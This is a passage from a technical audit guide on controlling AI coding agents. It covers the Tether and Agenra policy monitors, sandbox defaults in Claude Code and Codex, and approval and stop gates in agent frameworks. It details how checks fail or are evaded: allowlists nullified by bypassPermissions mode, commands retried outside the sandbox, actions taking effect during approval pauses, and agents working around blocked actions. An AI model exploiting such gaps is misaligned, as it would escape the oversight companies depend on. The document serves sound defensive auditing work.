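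Comparing individual requests is not enough when permissions can be used up. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent with two permissions, listed in order: delete B once, and delete A once. The agent can delete A and then B. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either object. Because the system uses the first permission that fits, deleting A now uses up the widened permission, and the agent can no longer complete the legitimate task by deleting B. The agent could also attempt to delete A twice, once under each permission, which the policy was not intended to allow.

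The policy system Agenra compares whole sequences of calls to find such problems. The researchers tested it on 51 policy changes they had written. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved every legitimate workflow and none of the other 30. A certified change can still be unsafe. In a task that allowed an agent to send a report only once, raising the limit to two preserved every workflow but let the agent send a second report.

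### How Tether enforces control D

Cedar would give the same answer to two identical upload requests, even if someone had put the inventory into the file between requests. To tell the uploads apart, a monitor has to keep a record of what the file contains. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this for commands an agent runs in a terminal.

Tether handles each command as follows:

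1. It runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, so that changes do not reach the real files.
2. It traces the command's system calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network requests at a local proxy.
3. It translates the trace into a sequence of abstract actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. There are 11 kinds.
4. It checks these actions against the policy and updates its security labels.
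5. It commits the file changes if the policy allows all the actions, and otherwise discards them.

Tether cannot undo a network request after releasing it, so it decides on each request as it arises, taking into account everything the command has done so far.

Translating a trace requires some guesswork, because system calls show which files a program read and wrote but not what it did with the data. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that information passed from the first to the second. This causes some false alarms, but the opposite assumption would miss leaks.

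The monitor keeps a state with three parts:

S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩.

T is the context taint, a label for the most confidential information the model has read so far. P is the agent's privilege, either ordinary user or administrator. σ is a map that gives a label to each file and network address. The confidentiality labels run from least to most restrictive:

Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Sensitive ⊑ Secret.

The symbol ⊑ means "no more restrictive than", and ⊔ takes the more restrictive of two labels. Tether can also track whether data is trusted, using a second set of labels. For confidentiality, the main rules for file contents are:

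| Action | Change to the state |
|---|---|
| The model reads file r | T ← T ⊔ σ(r) |
| The agent writes to file r from its own context | σ(r) ← σ(r) ⊔ T |
| A program copies file s to file d | σ(d) ← σ(s) ⊔ loc(d) |
| A program uploads file s | None |

Here loc(d) is the label for the location of the folder that contains d. Uploading changes no labels, so the protection comes from a policy rule that Tether applies before releasing the request. A suitable rule for control D allows an upload only if

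T ⊔ σ(s) ⊑ Public.

Tether's own running example is almost exactly control D. A company wants an agent to upload status reports to an outside site without ever sending its inventory there. At the start, the inventory is Sensitive, the report is Public, and T is Public because the model has read nothing confidential. The folder's location is also Public. The agent then runs three commands:

| Command | Report's label before | Check or update | Decision | Report's label after |
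|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Public ⊔ Public = Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory into the report | Public | σ(report) ← Sensitive ⊔ Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report again | Sensitive | Public ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, but the copy between them changed the report's label. Tether allows the copy because the data stays inside the company. If the agent moved the inventory through several temporary files first, each would receive the Sensitive label and Tether would still deny the upload. A different report copied from a public template would remain Public, and the agent could upload it.

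A label can also become less restrictive. If a program overwrote the report with the public template, the copy rule would replace the Sensitive label with Public. In ActPlane, the kernel control that also attaches labels to files, a file keeps its old labels when it gains new ones. Replacing the label is more precise, but Tether must correctly distinguish overwriting a file from adding to it, because when a program adds to a file, Tether combines the labels of the old and new contents.

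The copy in the example left T unchanged because the inventory's contents never reached the model. If the agent had displayed the inventory in its terminal, T would have become Sensitive, and the rule would have blocked every later upload, even of public files. Tether therefore avoids the extreme caution that control D would otherwise require, but only if programs move the data without the model reading it.

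A monitor that keeps a history of events instead of labels has more trouble with long chains. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to past tool calls. One Dogwood rule can catch an upload that follows a single copy, but two copies in a row need another rule. With m kinds of copying action and chains of up to k copies, the number of patterns is

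m + m² + … + mᵏ.

Covering three kinds of action and four copies already requires 120 patterns, and none of them would match a fifth copy. A broader Dogwood rule could block any file written after someone read the inventory, but it would also block the harmless report made from the template.

Tether monitors terminal commands, so enforcing control D across the whole company would also require an equivalent check on the operations agent's mail tool. Sistla and colleagues leave systems with several agents to future work.

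### What the proofs about Tether cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote the monitor in Lean and proved four properties of its policy language:

- Adding permissive rules cannot override an existing denial.
- If one policy requires another, nothing in the first can bypass the second.
- The order in which someone lists the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action leaves the labels, taint and privilege unchanged.

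These properties hold for every policy in the language, including a useless policy that allows everything. For the 24-rule policy in their experiments, the researchers proved seven more specific guarantees, including that a confined agent cannot modify certain system files, gain administrator privileges after reading sensitive data, or send sensitive data anywhere except local machines and named services. A language model drafted the proofs, but nobody has to trust the model because Lean rejects faulty proofs.

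The guarantees cover sequences of actions of any length, because the proof shows that if a guarantee holds before an allowed action, it also holds afterwards. Testing can cover only a finite number of sequences. Like other monitors that watch one run at a time, Tether can enforce only certain kinds of requirement.

The guarantee about Sensitive data is the important one for control D, and it depends on the labels the company assigns at the start. The policy in the experiments allowed Internal data to leave, so if an employee had labelled the inventory Internal, Tether could have let the agent upload it without contradicting the theorem.

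The proofs also cover only sequences of abstract actions, not real commands. The researchers tested the translation between the two by generating random chains of file operations whose correct labels they knew. They carried out each operation by a randomly chosen method, such as a standard copying program or a pipeline of several programs, and compared Tether's final labels and decision with the correct ones. Such testing can find mistakes in the translation but cannot prove that none remain.

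### What the experiments measured

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two coding-agent benchmarks. Some runs contained only the assigned task, and others also contained an attack. They compared Tether with an implementation of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews actions. They tested auto mode with its normal instructions alone and with Tether's policy added.

| | Attacks blocked, first benchmark | Attacks blocked, second benchmark | Harmless runs blocked, first benchmark | Harmless runs blocked, second benchmark |
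|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 145 of 145 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto mode | 173 of 199 | 142 of 145 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Auto mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 143 of 145 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether's recall was therefore 100%, but only on runs that the researchers considered in scope. Every action in these runs had to take place in the foreground, where Tether could trace it, and had to be of a kind that Tether models. The researchers excluded runs that used background processes or databases, runs that they could not replay properly, and attacks that broke no rule about how data moves, such as a harmful change to code in a file the agent was allowed to edit.

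Sistla and colleagues don't say how many runs these exclusions removed. They report that 28.2% of runs in the first benchmark and 22.1% in the second required a judgment about the content, and that another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved background processes or databases. If these are percentages of all replayable runs, only about 35% of the first benchmark and 6% of the second remained in scope. They don't specify what the percentages are based on, so these estimates are uncertain, but Tether evidently left a large part of both benchmarks unjudged.

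Tether can detect background processes and database connections without determining what they do, so a stricter policy could block them all. That policy would also stop legitimate work that needs a database, and Sistla and colleagues give no false-positive rate for it.

The exclusions also favour Tether in the comparison with auto mode, because the test left out harmful code changes, which a reviewing model could in principle recognise. On the remaining runs, the model performed surprisingly badly with an explicit policy. It blocked fewer harmless runs than before but also fewer attacks, because it did not consistently block connections that the policy prohibited.

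Tether's figures also call for caution because the researchers developed the policy by repeatedly testing drafts on benchmark runs and revising the rules that performed poorly. They set up each task from its description alone, without information about the attack, but the shared rules had already benefited from this feedback. The results show that a single policy can separate these harmful and harmless runs, but not how well it would do on unfamiliar tasks.

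Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task had not requested, and seven involved connections to hosts that the task had not declared. Those 57 blocks were arguably correct under Tether's policy, although a company might prefer to ask a person. The other 17 involved reading confidential files, often during a search through many folders. Tether cannot determine whether the agent used what the search program read, so it treats that content as used.

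### The verified part of Agenra and the code around it

Agenra has a similar division between what its designers proved and what they assumed, which Shivakumar and colleagues describe unusually clearly. In their main example, an agent may send Alice the public fields of a private report, but only once and only to her address in a designated directory. A core written in Lean, surrounded by Python code, checks every call.

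| The Lean core | What the core has to trust |
|---|---|
| Compares the call with the permissions and checks how many uses remain | The Python code that translates the written policy |
| Combines the labels of the values in the call | The labels on the original data, and a complete list of each value's sources |
| Checks which operation produced an argument, if a rule requires it | The claim that this operation really removes the private fields |
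| Compares Alice's address with the one from the directory | The directory itself |
| Uses up an approval before the tool runs | The reviewer's judgement, and the Python code that then runs the tool |

The core stores values itself, so the agent cannot claim to be sending the public summary while supplying the private report. It also counts each attempt against the limit before the tool runs, so the agent cannot use a mail service failure to justify a second attempt.

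Some of the core's functions lack complete proofs, and the proofs assume that the system processes one call at a time. Even so, the arrangement leaves an auditor much less code to inspect by hand. It also shows how much can go wrong that the proofs don't cover.

### Missing rules, wrong models and faulty code

A monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. Agenra's original policy for the report required that the text be public, but not that it come from the step that extracts the report's public fields. In trials with live agents, Agenra would have allowed five attempts to send Alice unrelated public text. A check that the researchers had written by hand rejected all five. After the trials, the researchers added a rule about the text's origin, and Agenra then rejected the five attempts while allowing all six legitimate ways of completing the task.

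The new rule specified which operation must produce the text but not what that operation must work on, so the agent could still run the extraction step on unrelated content and send the result. Another rule closed this gap. Proving more theorems about the original policy would not have revealed either omission unless someone had thought to state the missing requirement. Comparing the policy's decisions with those of a separately written check gives some chance of finding such an omission.

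Automatic translation makes omissions more likely. FORGE can use a language model to turn written instructions into Datalog, and Palumbo and colleagues warn that the model may leave out a clause or invent a rule. They recommend checking that each requirement has a rule and that each rule is based on a requirement. A person can make both checks with a simple table.

Even when the policy is right, a monitor can make the wrong decision if it has incorrect information about what an action does. Shivakumar and colleagues tested a tool that deleted several items at once but whose declaration omitted some of its effects. Agenra checked the declared effects correctly and allowed a deletion that it should have blocked. The earlier finding that about a tenth of tools on public MCP servers don't match their descriptions suggests that such errors are common wherever a monitor relies on declarations.

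Language models can introduce the same error. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, describe a system that uses a solver before deployment to search for any combination of facts r and decision v such that

policy(r, v) and not safe(r, v).

The company deploys the policy only if the solver finds none. The search covers every combination of values in a fixed set of records, so its result is guaranteed for those records. At run time, however, a language model supplies some of the values, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If the model misclassifies the source, ActGov applies a verified policy to a false description and may allow a harmful action. Tether reduces this risk by observing what a command does instead of relying on a description, but its drawbacks include the 17 false alarms from confidential files.

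Finally, the trusted computing base may contain faults. Amazon's engineers proved Cedar's properties in a Lean model, but they wrote the version that companies use separately, in Rust. Because the proofs cover only the model, the engineers test the Rust version against it by generating large numbers of random policies and requests and checking that both give the same answers. By 2024, this and related tests had found nearly two dozen bugs.

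Tether's trusted base is much larger. It includes the operating system, the tracing program, the temporary file layer, the network proxy, the translation into abstract actions, and Lean itself. The translation was the weak point. A model trying to defeat Tether using only in-scope actions initially succeeded 40% of the time, partly because the tracer did not handle one way of linking files. After three rounds of repairs, its success rate was 0%. The tests show that the researchers fixed the faults they had found, but because all the tests used the same attacking model and just ten tasks, they give only modest evidence that few other faults remain.

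## Does the sandbox confine what its documentation says?

Under the example company's control C, shell commands may write only inside the project folder and reach only listed hosts. The control depends on a sandbox, so an auditor has to find out where the sandbox's boundary is, which commands run inside it, and what software must work correctly for the boundary to hold.

### Sandbox mechanisms and what each one relies on

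A sandbox can restrict which files a program can read or write, which hosts it can contact, which other processes it can affect, and which credentials it can use. Most products combine several mechanisms to do this.

A system-call filter makes the kernel refuse certain kinds of request, such as opening a particular type of connection. It cannot read the file names in a request, so it cannot limit writes to one folder. A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs a separate operating system with its own kernel. An egress proxy is a program outside the sandbox that receives outgoing connections and forwards only those to approved hosts.

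| Mechanism | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|
| System-call filter | The kernel, and the list of calls to refuse |
| Container | The host's kernel, and the program that sets up the container |
| Virtual machine | The software that runs virtual machines, and anything the machine shares with the host |
| Egress proxy | The proxy and its list of hosts, whatever blocks connections that avoid the proxy, and the approved hosts themselves |

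These components do fail. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) lists a since-patched flaw in a program that sets up many of the world's containers. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends a virtual machine for the strongest separation, but warns that no kind of sandbox removes the risk. An agent that can write to the project folder can damage the project, and one with any network access can leak whatever it can read.

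Credentials need separate treatment because a program that can read a password can use it wherever the network rules allow. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect. A company can name files and variables to hide from sandboxed commands, or give the commands a placeholder that the proxy replaces with the real value in requests to approved hosts. The placeholder keeps the password from the agent, but the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. For agents that run in a customer's own environment, OpenAI assumes that code written by the agent can read the key stored there. OpenAI therefore limits that key to connecting the environment and tells customers to keep their main key elsewhere.

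### The defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use similar mechanisms on a developer's machine. On Linux, both build a container-like view around each command, and on macOS both use Apple's Seatbelt framework. Their documented defaults differ much more, as Anthropic and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describe them:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
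| Is the sandbox on? | No, the user has to turn it on | Yes |
| Where can commands write? | The working folder, a temporary folder, and any folders the user has added | The workspace, which includes temporary folders, except for some protected settings and version-control files |
| Which hosts can they reach? | None until a person, a rule or a classifier approves one | None, because network access is off |
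| What runs outside it? | File and web tools, MCP servers, and hooks | MCP servers, app connectors, browser tools, and commands approved to run outside |

Control C would be false as written under either product's default settings, since both let commands write to temporary folders. The company could block those folders with a custom profile in Codex, or it could correct its documentation. A stray temporary file would probably do little harm, but an auditor who overlooked the difference would be certifying a false statement.

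Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing far more than reading. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials. This doesn't breach control C, which doesn't cover reading. But apart from limiting which hosts a command can reach, the sandbox does little to enforce control D, which keeps the inventory file inside the company.

The products also respond differently when a sandbox cannot start. If a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the company has set it to exit. OpenAI's *Permissions* says that Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if the operating system cannot enforce the selected policy.

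### When a list of allowed domains blocks nothing

The effective configuration is the set of restrictions that apply to a running process. It can differ from any settings file an auditor reads, because both products combine settings from several places, and some settings change the effect of others.

Claude Code's list of allowed domains specifies which hosts sandboxed commands can reach without approval. When approvals are on, a connection to any other host waits for a decision. If the company lists two hosts but runs the agent in bypassPermissions mode, in which the harness stops asking for approval, sandboxed commands can also reach hosts that are not on the list, according to Anthropic. A separate list of denied domains blocks connections in every mode.

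The list of allowed domains is a real limit only if the company also turns on strictAllowlist or a similar setting reserved for administrators. Claude Code accepts strictAllowlist only in the user's settings, in the organisation's managed settings, or on the command line. It ignores strictAllowlist in a project's own settings file, where an auditor would naturally look.

Even then, it restricts only commands that run inside the sandbox. A company can exempt named commands, which then run with the user's full access. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can also try to rerun it outside. A person or a classifier usually decides whether to allow this, but in bypassPermissions mode the command normally runs without review. The company can disable these retries with another setting. Control C therefore depends on at least four settings and a list of exemptions.

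Codex has a similar problem. Turning on network access gives commands unrestricted access unless the company also turns on the network_proxy feature, which applies the rules about hosts. A company that turned on network access and wrote a list of hosts but left network_proxy off would have no limit on outgoing connections. Turning on network_proxy by itself doesn't grant any access.

Older settings can also override Codex's newer permission profiles, which are still in beta and combine rules about files and hosts. OpenAI says that if any loaded configuration file contains the older sandbox_mode setting, Codex uses the older settings instead of the default profile, unless an administrator has set a list of permitted profiles. One forgotten sandbox_mode line could therefore disable the documented profile.

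Some questions about the effective configuration have no clear answer in the documentation. For example, a Codex profile can enable the network but list no hosts. One passage in *Permissions* describes full network access in this case, and another states that Codex blocks requests to every domain. Both could be correct under different conditions, but an auditor would have to test such a profile to find out.

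Organisations can reduce this uncertainty by taking the choice away from individual developers. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company limits its staff to the two sandboxed modes and manages the network policy centrally. The policy allows expected hosts, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### A test plan for control C

An auditor can test control C in five steps:

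1. Determine the effective configuration from a running command.
2. Attempt one harmless forbidden operation for each restriction.
3. Confirm from outside the sandbox that the operation had no effect.
4. Confirm that similar permitted work still succeeds.
5. Repeat the attempts from child processes and sub-agents.

Claude Code's sandbox panel shows the settings that result from combining all the files, and Codex can list the folders in its workspace. Both reports come from the harness itself. On Linux, an auditor can compare them with the kernel's record of a process, which includes its user account, the folders it can see, and whether a system-call filter is active. The auditor has to inspect a command while it runs, because Claude Code puts this sandbox around each command and not around itself.

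Anthropic also offers a separate program that confines the whole of Claude Code. If its settings file is missing, the program still starts, using strict built-in limits, so Anthropic warns against treating a clean start as proof that the settings loaded.

For control C, the attempts could be:

| Restriction | Forbidden attempt | Evidence from outside | Permitted attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands write only in the project folder | Create an empty file in the user's home folder, and another in the temporary folder | Another program looks for the files | Create an empty file in the project folder |
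| Commands reach only listed hosts | Request a blank page from the company's own test server, which is not on the list | The test server's log | Request a page from a listed host |

The agent has to make these attempts through its shell tool. A command that a person types at Claude Code's own prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so it doesn't test the sandbox. If the model offers to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, the auditor should decline and record that the offer was possible. If the model won't make the attempt, the test has no result, and the auditor shouldn't count it as a pass.

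Codex includes a command that runs any program under its sandbox without involving a model, which makes tests easy to repeat. These tests check only the sandbox, so an auditor also needs to test whether the harness runs the agent's commands inside it.

An error message is weak evidence that a restriction worked. Most database programs, for example, ignore the proxy that Claude Code provides, so they fail to reach even approved hosts. A test that used one of them would seem to show that the list of approved hosts was enforced, whatever was on it. The test server's log shows whether a request arrived, and a kernel sensor like guardscope's would show whether a connection left the machine. The auditor should also try each forbidden action once with the sandbox off, on a machine that contains nothing of value. If the action still fails, something other than the sandbox is causing the failure.

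The permitted attempts guard against a similar mistake, because a machine with a broken network connection would pass every test of forbidden hosts.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox also covers sub-agents (helpers that the main agent starts for part of a task) and programs that a command starts. It covers background sessions only if their own settings turn it on. The auditor should test each of these separately, in every permission mode the company's staff use. The auditor may also want to try the same operations through the file tools and MCP servers. If they succeed there, that wouldn't breach control C, which concerns only shell commands, but whoever wrote the control might not expect it.

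*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes Boundary-Bench, which automates much of this procedure. The software runs coding agents under restrictions to measure how their performance changes. Before an agent starts, Boundary-Bench attempts each forbidden operation directly, then indirectly, such as from a child process. It also checks that permitted operations succeed. If a required check fails, it discards the sandbox and builds a new one, so no agent runs without the intended restrictions. A company could run similar checks at little cost whenever it starts an agent.

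### Why a passed test doesn't prove isolation

These tests show that a restriction is active for the operations and routes tested. Isolation requires restrictions to hold for every operation and route, and a failure to break in doesn't establish that, as Anderson's panel argued about attack exercises. Even a thousand refusals give no estimate of the chance that the next attempt will succeed, because an attacker, or an agent that keeps looking for a way to finish its task, doesn't choose routes at random.

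Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy checked a host's name against its list of allowed hosts but then connected to whatever address the name led to, including addresses on the user's own machine. A test with an unlisted host would have correctly passed on those versions, because the list was active. Only a test with a listed name that led to a local address would have found the gap. The current proxy refuses most such connections. It still doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default, and it relies on the host name that the program supplies.

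The sandbox also limits only what happens inside it, and trusted programs outside may later act on files the agent wrote inside the sandbox.

Published evaluations of sandboxes have similar limits. In July 2026 Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on how to control what agents execute, including five on isolation and six on access control. None of the eleven compared its approach with one from the other group on a shared benchmark. These papers therefore don't show whether a sandbox or a permission system would stop more of the same attacks, or how much a company gains by using both.

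Rashidi also concludes, too strongly, that all eleven papers measured their defences against attacks that their own authors had constructed. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE, one of the six access-control systems, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that other researchers had built. By Rashidi's own descriptions, some of the isolation papers are about speed or convenience, not stopping attacks. The concern about developers designing their own tests is still reasonable. One sandbox in the review intercepted 100% of high-risk commands in its developers' own evaluation, but that figure depends entirely on which commands they thought to include.

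Results can be very different when the test material comes from elsewhere. Rashidi cites ShellSieve, a system that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the kind of evasion. Rashidi recommends retesting other defences with the same material. This would be a demanding test for harness rules that examine a command's text. It would probably be less useful for testing an operating-system sandbox, which applies the same limits regardless of how the command is worded.

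At the Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 hacking contest, outside attackers demonstrated vulnerabilities in the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded modes without permission checks and required an attack to cross a security boundary during ordinary use. The attackers found these flaws even though the products' developers had strong reasons to find them first. The contest covered the agents as a whole, so the results don't show how many of the flaws were in a sandbox.

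### How often agents meet the boundary

Boundary-Bench also provides some of the best figures on what happens when agents work inside an active sandbox. In August 2026 Davidovich and colleagues reported on 12 models, each running in a coding harness, which attempted 89 programming tasks three times at each of three policy levels. Each level keeps the restrictions of the one before:

- **Control:** the agent has administrator rights, a writable file system and an open network connection.
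- **Non-root:** the agent runs as an ordinary user.
- **NIST-derived high:** the agent can also write only to its workspace and a few other folders, can reach only 205 listed domains and its model's provider, and has no means of regaining privileges.

The name of the strictest level refers to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The researchers mapped the network limits to the catalogue's controls on boundary protection, the file limits mainly to its controls on access and information flow, and the privilege limits to its controls on least privilege. They explain that the mapping records where the restrictions came from and is not a claim of compliance.

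At the strictest level, agents attempted at least one blocked action in 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records, or about a third. They attempted blocked network connections in 500 runs, blocked uses of privilege in 283, and blocked file operations in 158. More than a third of the 3,204 runs at this level had incomplete records, and those runs may have differed from the rest. The rate also depended heavily on the task, and on 14 tasks no run with a complete record included a blocked action.

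Seven tasks became impossible under the strictest policy, most of them because they required writing to a protected folder. On the other 82, the runs ended as follows:

| Outcome | Control | Non-root | NIST-derived high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

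About three quarters of the drop in success rate had already occurred at the non-root level. The limits on files and hosts, which resemble control C, and the tighter limits on privileges together came with a further drop of only 1.8 percentage points. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. Across all 89 tasks, the drop under the strictest policy ranged from 7.1 to 18.3 points, and the average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%.

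Agents rarely gave up when the sandbox blocked them. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of one model on two tasks and traced almost all the extra cost to workarounds, such as building a tool from source when the agent could not install it normally. The agents were trying to finish the task with what remained available, so a sandbox gets tested during ordinary work as well as during attacks. The agents received only ordinary system errors. Agents complied much more often when ActPlane explained its refusals, so clearer messages might recover some of the success lost to the restrictions.

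The study measured how much the restrictions reduced task success, not how well they resist attack. The drop depended on whether a task's published solution still worked under the strictest policy. Success fell by 2.0 points on the 50 tasks where it did, a change the researchers could not distinguish from chance, and by 15.8 points on the 32 that needed a different solution. A company can therefore predict which restrictions will cause trouble by replaying known solutions to its own routine tasks inside the sandbox before any agent uses it. Otherwise staff are likely to discover these restrictions one failure at a time and add an exemption for each, until the sandbox's boundary no longer matches control C.

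## Do approval and stop controls hold an action back?

A sandbox applies the same limits for as long as a program runs, but an approval gate also has to act at the right moment. The example company's control B requires a person to approve every email before it goes out. An email sent one second before the person answers breaks the control, even if the person then approves it. Stop buttons and time limits also depend on timing.

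### What people expect a pause to do

Most developers use the pause built into their agent framework, and the framework's documentation shapes what they expect it to do. LangChain's documentation for LangGraph says an interrupt pauses "graph execution", where the graph is the network of steps in the agent program. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to its Agents SDK, says "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". Neither page mentions that other actions may go ahead during the pause.

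In *Stop Means Stop*, independent researcher Sajjad Khan turned such expectations into four clauses and tested six frameworks against them in mid-2026. Khan defines an action as taking effect when the tool can no longer take it back. An email, for example, takes effect when a mail server accepts it, not when it is composed.

| Clause | What people expect | What counts as a violation in the tests |
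|---|---|---|
| B1, approval | No gated action takes effect between the pause and the decision | A parallel action takes effect while the run waits |
| B2, rejection | A rejected action never takes effect | The action has already taken effect when the rejection arrives |
| B3, resumption | Each action takes effect at most once | An action from before the pause happens again after approval |
| B4, cancellation or timeout | Nothing more takes effect once the caller learns that the run has stopped | An action takes effect after that point |

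No vendor has formally promised these four things. Khan infers them from the documentation and feature names, and therefore calls a violation a contract mismatch, not necessarily a bug. The evidence for this reading is mixed. A LangGraph maintainer opened an issue about the missing barrier when several interrupts are pending, which suggests that at least one insider expected one. But LangChain's page also explains how to respond when several parallel branches have paused, and a careful developer could infer that a pause applies only to its own branch. For B3, the same page contradicts the expectation by warning that a step restarts from its beginning after approval.

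### Testing six frameworks without a model

For each clause, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could show a violation. Ordinary functions replaced the model, and each action was an entry in a log that recorded when and how often it took effect. Khan fixed the violation condition before running the test, so every result was yes or no, and no model's behaviour could influence it. Such tests can show that a failure is possible and what causes it, but not how common it is.

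| Framework | Does a parallel action take effect during the approval pause? | Does an earlier action repeat on resumption? | Does an action take effect after cancellation? | Does an action take effect after a reported timeout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
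| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No gate before execution | Not tested | Yes | No, but it takes effect after the deadline |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Five of the six frameworks have a gate before execution, and in all five a parallel action took effect while the run waited for a decision, so a rejection would have come too late to prevent it. LangGraph.js is a JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five represent four independent designs. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no gate to test. The table omits B2 because it failed wherever B1 did.

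These results apply to specific releases. Khan tested LangGraph 1.2.7, for example, but LangChain's documentation now describes a feature that requires 1.2.12. A company should rerun the tests on its own version, which takes little compute because they don't need a model.

### Why the pause reaches only one branch

LangGraph works in rounds. All the steps that are ready run in parallel, and the next round starts when they have finished. An interrupt suspends only its own branch, and LangGraph waits for the other branches in that round to finish before it returns control to the program that shows someone the approval request. A parallel action can therefore take effect before anyone has seen the request.

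Khan checked this explanation on 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, each with one approval gate:

- All 577 actions on other branches in the gate's own round took effect during the pause.
- None of the 331 parallel actions due in later rounds did.
- None of the 363 actions that came after the gate on its own path did.

LangGraph thus reliably held the actions that the workflow had placed behind the gate. The actions that got through had no gate of their own. A maintainer could fairly reply that nobody had asked for approval of those actions, and the word "gated" in B1 is consistent with that reply. Khan answers that people read "the run pauses" as covering everything in the run. An auditor has to find out whether the company's own documentation relies on the pause holding only gated actions or everything in the run, but doesn't have to settle which reading is right.

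The other frameworks organise parallel work through events, messages between steps, or several tool calls in one model reply, but the outcome was the same. Khan argues that any framework with parallel branches and a gate that suspends only its own branch has three options. It can make consequential branches wait for every gate in the round, which gives up some parallelism. It can let some actions through. Or it can send each consequential action to a component, inside or outside the framework, that checks for a pending decision before the action takes effect.

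### Control B as a timeline

Suppose the example company decides to change suppliers. The operations agent drafts an order to the new supplier and a cancellation to the old one. The developers wrote one approval step that displays both emails and assumed it would hold both, but the step that sends the cancellation is on a parallel branch. The times below are illustrative.

| Time | With the framework's own pause | With a gate that every email must pass |
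|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One branch requests approval for both emails, and the other starts sending the cancellation | The same |
| 0.1 seconds | The mail server accepts the cancellation, which violates B1 | The gate holds the cancellation |
| 0.2 seconds | The approver's screen shows both emails | The same |
| 40 seconds | The approver rejects both, but the cancellation has already gone, which violates B2 | The approver rejects both, and neither goes out |

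Khan reproduced this order of events with a real web request, which reached a local server 512 milliseconds before the rejection. The test script set that delay, so only the order is meaningful.

The developers could avoid this failure by putting the pause inside the mail tool, as LangChain's documentation describes, so that each email waits for its own decision. This works only if every tool that can send email has such a pause. The search for unguarded routes in an agent's dependency graph is meant to check that.

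Approval can also cause the system to repeat an action. For example, the approval step might email the purchasing manager that two messages are waiting, then pause. When the approver agrees, LangGraph restarts the step, so the manager gets a second email. That is only a nuisance, but repeating an order in the same way could be expensive.

### Resumption, cancellation and timeouts

Of the frameworks Khan tested for repeated actions, only the two versions of LangGraph repeated them. The other three keep a record of completed work and don't redo it. LangChain advises developers to put consequential actions after the pause, or to make them idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same result as doing them once.

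Whether cancellation stops a tool depends on how its code is written, so two tools with identical descriptions can behave differently when cancelled. Asynchronous Python code regularly returns control to the framework, which can stop it at those points. Cancellation worked in all three frameworks where Khan tested such code. Other tools run in a worker thread, and the framework can report that it has cancelled the run while the thread completes the action anyway. In JavaScript, even asynchronous code continued after cancellation.

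Other systems have similar limits. *Airlock* (2026), which proposes a way to contain failures in groups of agents, lists the stop controls of several frameworks. In AutoGen, an older Microsoft framework, cancellation stops asynchronous tools but lets synchronous ones finish. A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, supports cancellation but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

The frameworks differed most on timeouts. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not allow its built-in timeout on a synchronous tool, which prevents that unsafe combination. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only after the late action had taken effect. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from the surrounding program.

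Temporal, a different kind of engine that records each completed step so that a workflow can survive crashes, didn't repeat actions when a workflow resumed. But parallel actions still took effect during an approval pause, and some tools kept running after cancellation or a timeout. Neither behavior contradicts Temporal's documentation, so Khan doesn't count them as mismatches.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) says that after a stop, the harness should start no new tool or model requests, withdraw every open approval request, and stop any helper agents. If an approval request stays on the screen, someone who clicks "Allow" after the stop can still start the action. The paper recommends testing a stop in each phase of a run, and repeating the test thirty times for phases where events can race each other. One of its own stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause.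 If a fault appears in one run out of ten, a single test misses it 90% of the time, while thirty independent tests all miss it only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

### How often models trigger the gap

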